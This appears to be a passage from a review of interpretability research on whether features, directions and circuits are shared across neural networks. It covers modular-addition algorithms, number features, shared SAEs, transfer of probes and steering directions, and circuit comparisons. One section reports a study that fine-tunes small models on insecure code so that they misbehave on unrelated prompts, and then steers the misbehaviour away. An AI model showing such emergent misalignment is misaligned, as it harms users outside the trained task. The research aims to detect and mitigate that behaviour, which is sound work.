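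In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

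A neuron with a given frequency responds to a run of neighbouring numbers on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call this run an approximate coset. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another, so the network can identify a single answer by combining a few frequencies.

This account leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses m frequencies chosen at random and adds up their scores. With probability at least p, the correct answer will lead every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score if

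m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of n. For a 50% chance of a 10% lead, 4 frequencies are enough when n is 59, and 7 when n is 3,481 (59 squared). McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, for values of n across several orders of magnitude, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well.

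Some of the same researchers followed up with *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the inputs to hidden neurons that share a frequency. These inputs should form a circle in a clock network and a filled disc in a pizza network, but the researchers found the disc in both, including in a trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found a doughnut-shaped surface in a network that receives its two inputs side by side instead of added together. The disc is a flattened version of that surface.

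Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice, and that clocks and pizzas are no longer a counterexample to universality. They seem right about the shape of the first layer, but it is less clear whether their explanation also covers the many networks that did not arrange numbers in circles.

### What each account rules out

If a description is abstract enough, it fits any network. Every network with perfect accuracy "combines its inputs and picks the right answer", so finding this in all of them is no evidence for universality. A shared algorithm is stronger evidence if its description rules out other ways the networks could have solved the task.

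The approximate remainder algorithm excludes fairly little. It allows any choice of frequencies, so it can't be used to predict how two seeds will differ. The formula also gives a sufficient number of frequencies, not a maximum. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about n/2 frequencies, which is all of them. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either trainable embeddings or more layers cuts the number sharply, but they don't know why. The logarithmic growth is real, but it holds only for some designs. McCracken and colleagues also suggest that approximate cosets will turn up in networks trained on any group, but they have not tested the groups between clock arithmetic and shuffles.

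The n/2 result also complicates the case against strong universality. If every network learns every frequency, the seed doesn't affect which frequencies a network learns, and two networks will have the same set of features even if their individual neurons differ. The variation that Chughtai and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the networks learning only some of the available features.

The arrow account is much more restrictive because it specifies how the weights of different neurons must relate to one another. It failed for about half of the 100 networks, whereas all of them had neurons that were constant on cosets and used a single representation, as the two earlier accounts require. The evidence for a common algorithm is therefore stronger for single neurons than for complete circuits.

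Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, set a stricter test by calculating before training where a network should end up. For the group S5, their theory gives two smallest solutions, each occupying 16 of the 120 dimensions available to the embeddings. Networks confined to one of these from the start needed a median of 150 steps to generalise, compared with 64,050 for ordinary networks.

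The theory also predicts limits on the accuracy of networks that lack the right features. The sign representation, for example, gives all 60 even shuffles the same value, so a network restricted to it can be right at most 1/60 of the time, however long it trains. Jeong and colleagues found that accuracy stopped at the limits they had calculated. Their theory leaves open only the choice between the two solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the greater variety that Chughtai and colleagues saw across 50 seeds.

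### Number features in language models

Language models also learn periodic features for numbers, although they aren't trained specifically on clock arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 repeat at each possible period. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older methods that only learn word vectors. The same periods stood out even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

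The count shows that a periodic pattern need not be useful for arithmetic, so Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For remainders after division by 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance after training on the same text, although its period-10 pattern was stronger.

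They proved that the pattern is necessary for reading off remainders but not sufficient. Suppose a model places each number on a line at A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit). If B is small, numbers with the same last digit sit close together, and a classifier can separate the ten groups. As B grows, the groups spread out and overlap, but the differences between their averages and the strength of the period-10 pattern stay the same.

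To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues altered the training text. Swapping numbers between passages lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 29. Replacing every number with a random one, while preserving overall frequencies, lowered it to chance. The periodic pattern remained after both changes, so it evidently comes from the frequencies alone, while readable remainders depend on the contexts in which numbers appear. Architecture matters too, since LSTMs learned readable remainders once they had residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

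Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition and found that the learned features depended heavily on how numbers were split into tokens. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, the model had to add each block of digits modulo 1,000. Networks trained with two different optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights, learned the same periods, and remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read from them almost perfectly. When numbers had at most three digits and each was a single token, the task did not require modular addition, and the features varied with the optimiser and the random seed. The remainders could barely be read from these networks.

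## Whether findings about one model hold in another

Researchers can apply a finding from one model to another and measure how well it works there, even though nobody can read the full algorithm of a large language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that most of the field's work covers three families of models: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models, and GPT-based text models. It was still unclear how far the conclusions extend beyond them. Several studies from 2026 test this directly, using descriptions of features, directions in activation space, and circuits.

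### Descriptions of features

A new model normally needs a new SAE, and someone has to describe its latents again. Matching the new latents to old ones saves only part of this work, since even two SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their latents. *SharedSAE* avoids matching by giving four language models a single set of latents. The models (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3) have about a billion parameters each and use different tokenizers.

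Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The method cuts the training text into stretches that end at the same point for every model. For each stretch, it puts the four encoders' outputs on a common scale, adds them up for each latent, and activates in all four models the 128 latents with the highest totals. Training then penalises errors in reconstructing each model's activations from its own latents and from those of the other models.

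The shared latents explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The shared latents' activations also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents that were trained separately and then matched.

Training rewards agreement between the models, which may inflate the second figure. If the four models jointly determine which latents are active, each latent is on or off in all of them at once, and this alone produces some correlation. *SharedSAE* therefore includes a test in which each model's active latents are determined by its own activations alone, as they also are in half of the training steps. On average, 59 of the 128 latents were still active in all four models. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection. With separate selection, its correlations were lower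 than SharedSAE's, and the variance it explained in Gemma-3 fell from 63% to 25%.

Even this test can't completely remove the effect of training, because the encoders were trained with a loss that rewards agreement. The descriptions are more independent evidence because training never optimised them. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models averaged 0.85 across all four, but only 17% of latents had a description that good. The latents' effects on the models' outputs matched less well than their meanings did, and scores for those effects had an average correlation of 0.48 between models.

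The method can also add a model later by freezing the shared latents and training only a new encoder and decoder. The new encoder and decoder explained as much variance as a separate SAE for Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer had built none of the original four models. They explained 97% as much for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in most of its layers. If this also works for much larger models, researchers could write most descriptions once and reuse them.

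### Carrying a direction through a map

Many interpretability tools use a single direction in a model's activation space. A probe measures how far the activations point along a direction to read information from them, while steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. To use either in another model, researchers need a map between the two models' activation spaces.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested such maps on 110 ordered pairs of a source and a target, drawn from 11 instruction-tuned models in five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map that predicts the target's activations from the source's, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They then built a tool in the source with labelled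 examples, passed it through the map, and applied it to the target without using any of the target's labels.

One tool was a correctness direction for multiple-choice questions. It is the average difference, over 50 questions, between the activations for the correct answer and those for the wrong ones. The model's answer is then the candidate that lies furthest along this direction. Armstrong and colleagues measured success as recovery:

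R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E_carried is the accuracy with the carried tool, E_native the accuracy with a tool built in the target, and E₀ the accuracy with neither. On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 64% without a tool and 85% with its own. A carried direction that reached 80% would have a recovery of 16/21, or 76%. Recovery is negative if the carried tool does worse than no tool.

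The text used to fit the map made a very large difference. Besides ARC, the table covers TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and a probe for whether a review is positive. For the reviews, guessing gives 50% and the target models' own probes averaged 89.5%.

| Text used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
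| General questions and text from the tool's domain | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar text from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The map fitted on general questions did poorly on ARC, even though those questions included 600 from ARC itself. One possible reason is that the map was fitted only on questions, while the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer. Random directions did worse than no tool at all on both question sets and scored roughly at chance on the reviews. A steering direction for refusing requests also transferred much better when the map was fitted on prompts from its own domain, and control directions of equal size had almost no effect.

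### Why the fitting text matters

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by coverage. Regression can learn where to send a direction only if the fitting data vary along it. Where they don't, the penalty on large weights pushes the output to zero, and that part of the tool disappears. The coverage score measures how much of the tool survives:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Here δ is the tool's direction in the source, X holds the source's mean-centered activations on the fitting text, and λ is the penalty strength. S multiplies the part of δ along each main axis of the data by s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation along that axis. If δ has two equal parts, one along an axis with s = 99λ and the other along an axis with no variation, the map keeps 99% of the first and none of the second, so c = √((0.99² + 0²)/2) ≈ 0.70.

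If the two models' activations correspond linearly, apart from random noise, then the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²).

The factor κ is at least 1 and depends on the models and the tool. With full coverage, the carried direction is exactly right. Coverage of the ARC direction rose from 0.58 with general questions to 0.83 when the text included candidate answers. The bound still allows an angle of 34° or more at 0.83, so it can't alone explain a recovery of 88%. Across all pairs and maps, though, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 on both question sets and 0.45 for the review probe.

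The proof assumes that a linear correspondence exists, which is what proponents of universality want to establish. Armstrong and colleagues have some evidence for it. A more flexible, non-linear map predicted the target's activations only slightly better than a linear one. A linear map fitted to text on one subject did much worse on other subjects than predicting the average activation, but a single map fitted to text on nine subjects did about as well on each as a map fitted to that subject alone. This suggests that the models correspond over a wide range of text, and that maps fitted to one subject fail on others because they have to extrapolate.

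In practice, reusing a tool from another model saves a useful but modest amount of labelling. An ARC direction carried over from another model replaced about 25 labelled questions in the target model. Researchers still need access to the target's activations and must know what kind of text the tool applies to.

### Transfers that fail

A direction transferred from one model to another can change the second model's behaviour even when the effect isn't specific to that direction. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, which makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts too. Syed then counted how many of 115 answers to non-coding prompts contained code or references to insecure code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction lowered this count by 21 to 51, and control directions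 lowered it far less in three of the four models.

Directions mapped from another model lowered the number by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve pairs. But random directions, or ones at right angles to the mapped direction, lowered it about as much. Syed concludes that the effect probably comes from the target's sensitivity to being disturbed. The controls always had the same length as the direction being tested and did little within a model, so the mapped directions may have been long enough to disrupt the target whichever way they pointed. The maps may also have had poor coverage, since Syed seems to have fitted them on activations from before the fine-tuning. Either way, a change in behaviour is evidence of transfer only if it is larger than the change random directions produce.

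Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, raise a different doubt. They trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then tested them on other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, only about three points better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the activations that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

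They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. The experiment is weaker evidence against shared features in general, because a model has no obvious need to use a signal about whether it will be right. For instance, the activations might reflect how hard a question is, and the model could answer it the same way without that signal. A feature that feeds directly into the answer, such as the name of the city in question, would be a harder test.

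A direction transfers between models differently depending on whether it is used to read a model or to change it. Steering moves an activation, so one transfers a steering direction by applying the map from source to target. A probe scores the source's activations, so using it on the target requires first mapping the target's activations back into the source's coordinates.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering directions transfer among three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, for a total of twelve combinations of model pair and concept. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own direction,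 and did relatively worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

Part of the gap comes from the scale, on which the probes were already close to perfect. On a measure without that ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65–79%. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on text about the two concepts than on neutral text, which fits the coverage account. Still, a good probe result doesn't guarantee that steering will transfer equally well.

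### Translation and shared features

Two models can have different features even if a fitted map translates between them. Suppose one model has a single feature for positive reviews, while another has separate features for praise, recommendations and the absence of complaints. A linear map could send the single feature to a mixture of the other three. A probe carried over by this map might work perfectly in the second model, even though no feature there corresponds to the original. Sadeghi and Becker similarly note that their method tests what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two representations are identical.

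Any map that translates one model's activations into another's is enough for reusing a probe, but how well it supports the universality hypothesis depends on how much freedom the map has. A linear map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million adjustable weights and can stretch, shrink and mix directions in any way that improves the fit. A rotation can't stretch or shrink anything, so it works only if the two models already arrange their activations in the same way.

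In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) made this comparison with directions for individual words. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted maps between language models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. A rotation (with reflections allowed) achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. At least for these directions, then, most of the success of linear maps doesn't depend on their ability to stretch or skew the space.

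The rotations even worked between models trained on different kinds of data. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, and rotated it into a model that answers questions about images. Adding the rotated difference to a photograph of a dog changed the model's answer to "elephant". Rotations also mapped directions to and from image classifiers trained without any text.

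This is stronger evidence than a high similarity score for a whole layer, because it comes from specific directions that weren't used to fit the rotation. But it doesn't show that the models have the same features. Murphy and Brostow chose each direction by the word it promotes, and every model with that word in its vocabulary has such a direction, whether or not it represents the word as a separate feature. The test also leaves out features that don't correspond to a single word.

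### Circuits

A circuit is harder to carry over to another model because it consists of particular components of the first. Researchers usually search for the circuit in each model separately and compare the results.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) compares how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters judge which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

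Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is Anna. Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, disabled them, and compared how much this hurt performance with the effect of disabling random heads in the same layers.

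In Pythia, disabling the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy from 90% to 8%. Doing the same in OLMo raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. OLMo depended instead on heads that attend to the repeated name, and disabling them lowered its accuracy by 32 points. In OLMoE, the most important heads were those that attend to the correct name. Pythia also has such heads, but disabling them slightly raised its accuracy. Among the twelve combinations of task and model, no two had the same main cause with an effect of similar size.

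Xu's search procedure therefore works in all three models, but the circuits it finds differ. The models themselves differ in architecture, training data or both, and Xu had only one training run of each. We can't tell from the results which of these differences matters, or whether a second Pythia trained with a new seed would have matched the first.

Some aspects of a circuit may carry over from one model to another even when others don't. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks principles for predicting which ones will. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) separated several aspects in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active whenever the construct appeared, then excluded those that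 were also active when its keyword appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment.

The constructs with the highest share of neurons of their own were largely the same in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, and the circuits also grew differently from layer to layer. Wilam concludes that what the models represent is universal, but that they differ in where and how they process it.

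The evidence for the universal part is weaker than it sounds, because a similar ranking doesn't mean that the neurons do the same things. Wilam also attributes much of the ranking to how ambiguous each keyword is, which is a property of the programming language, so two models could have similar rankings while representing the constructs quite differently. The difference in location is more straightforward. In practice, it means that a tool designed for a certain layer of one model may have to be applied to a very different layer in another.

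The best evidence for shared circuits comes from vision. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained sparse features jointly on pairs of large image models, across several layers, and looked for the circuits that recognise particular classes. A few hundred features common to both circuits alone produced 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared features belonged to only one model's circuit, so two models can have the same feature and use it for different things.

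This seems to contradict the studies of language models, but the methods differ as well as the models. Thasarathan and colleagues looked for features that both models could share, whereas Xu compared heads, whose roles may vary even if the underlying features are the same. Joint training also favours what the models have in common, as it does with SharedSAE.

### How stable is a circuit within one model?

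A circuit that fails to carry over to another model may also fail on variants of the same task in the first model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four standard tasks, for example by changing the wording or the number of items. They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on the others, always within the same model. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that worked in both directions. In 86, only one of the two circuits worked on the other's variant, and in 7 neither did.

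In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found for the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on that object but only 27% on the eighth, so it could not replace a circuit for the eighth object. Two research groups studying different models with slightly different prompts could easily mistake a difference like this for a difference between the models.

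Circuits that look different can also do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, yet each worked on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also produced different circuits.

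Comparing lists of components is therefore weak evidence about whether two models use the same mechanism. This objection applies less to Xu's results, which are based on the damage from disabling heads. However, backup routes can hide such damage, and Pythia appears to have one for the sentence task. A fair comparison would test each model on several versions of the task and repeat the search within each model, to see whether results differ more between models than within them.

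Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, proposes basing explanations on quantities that stay the same across seeds and architectures, instead of on one model's components. Such explanations would be easier to apply to other models but perhaps less specific, as happened with modular addition.
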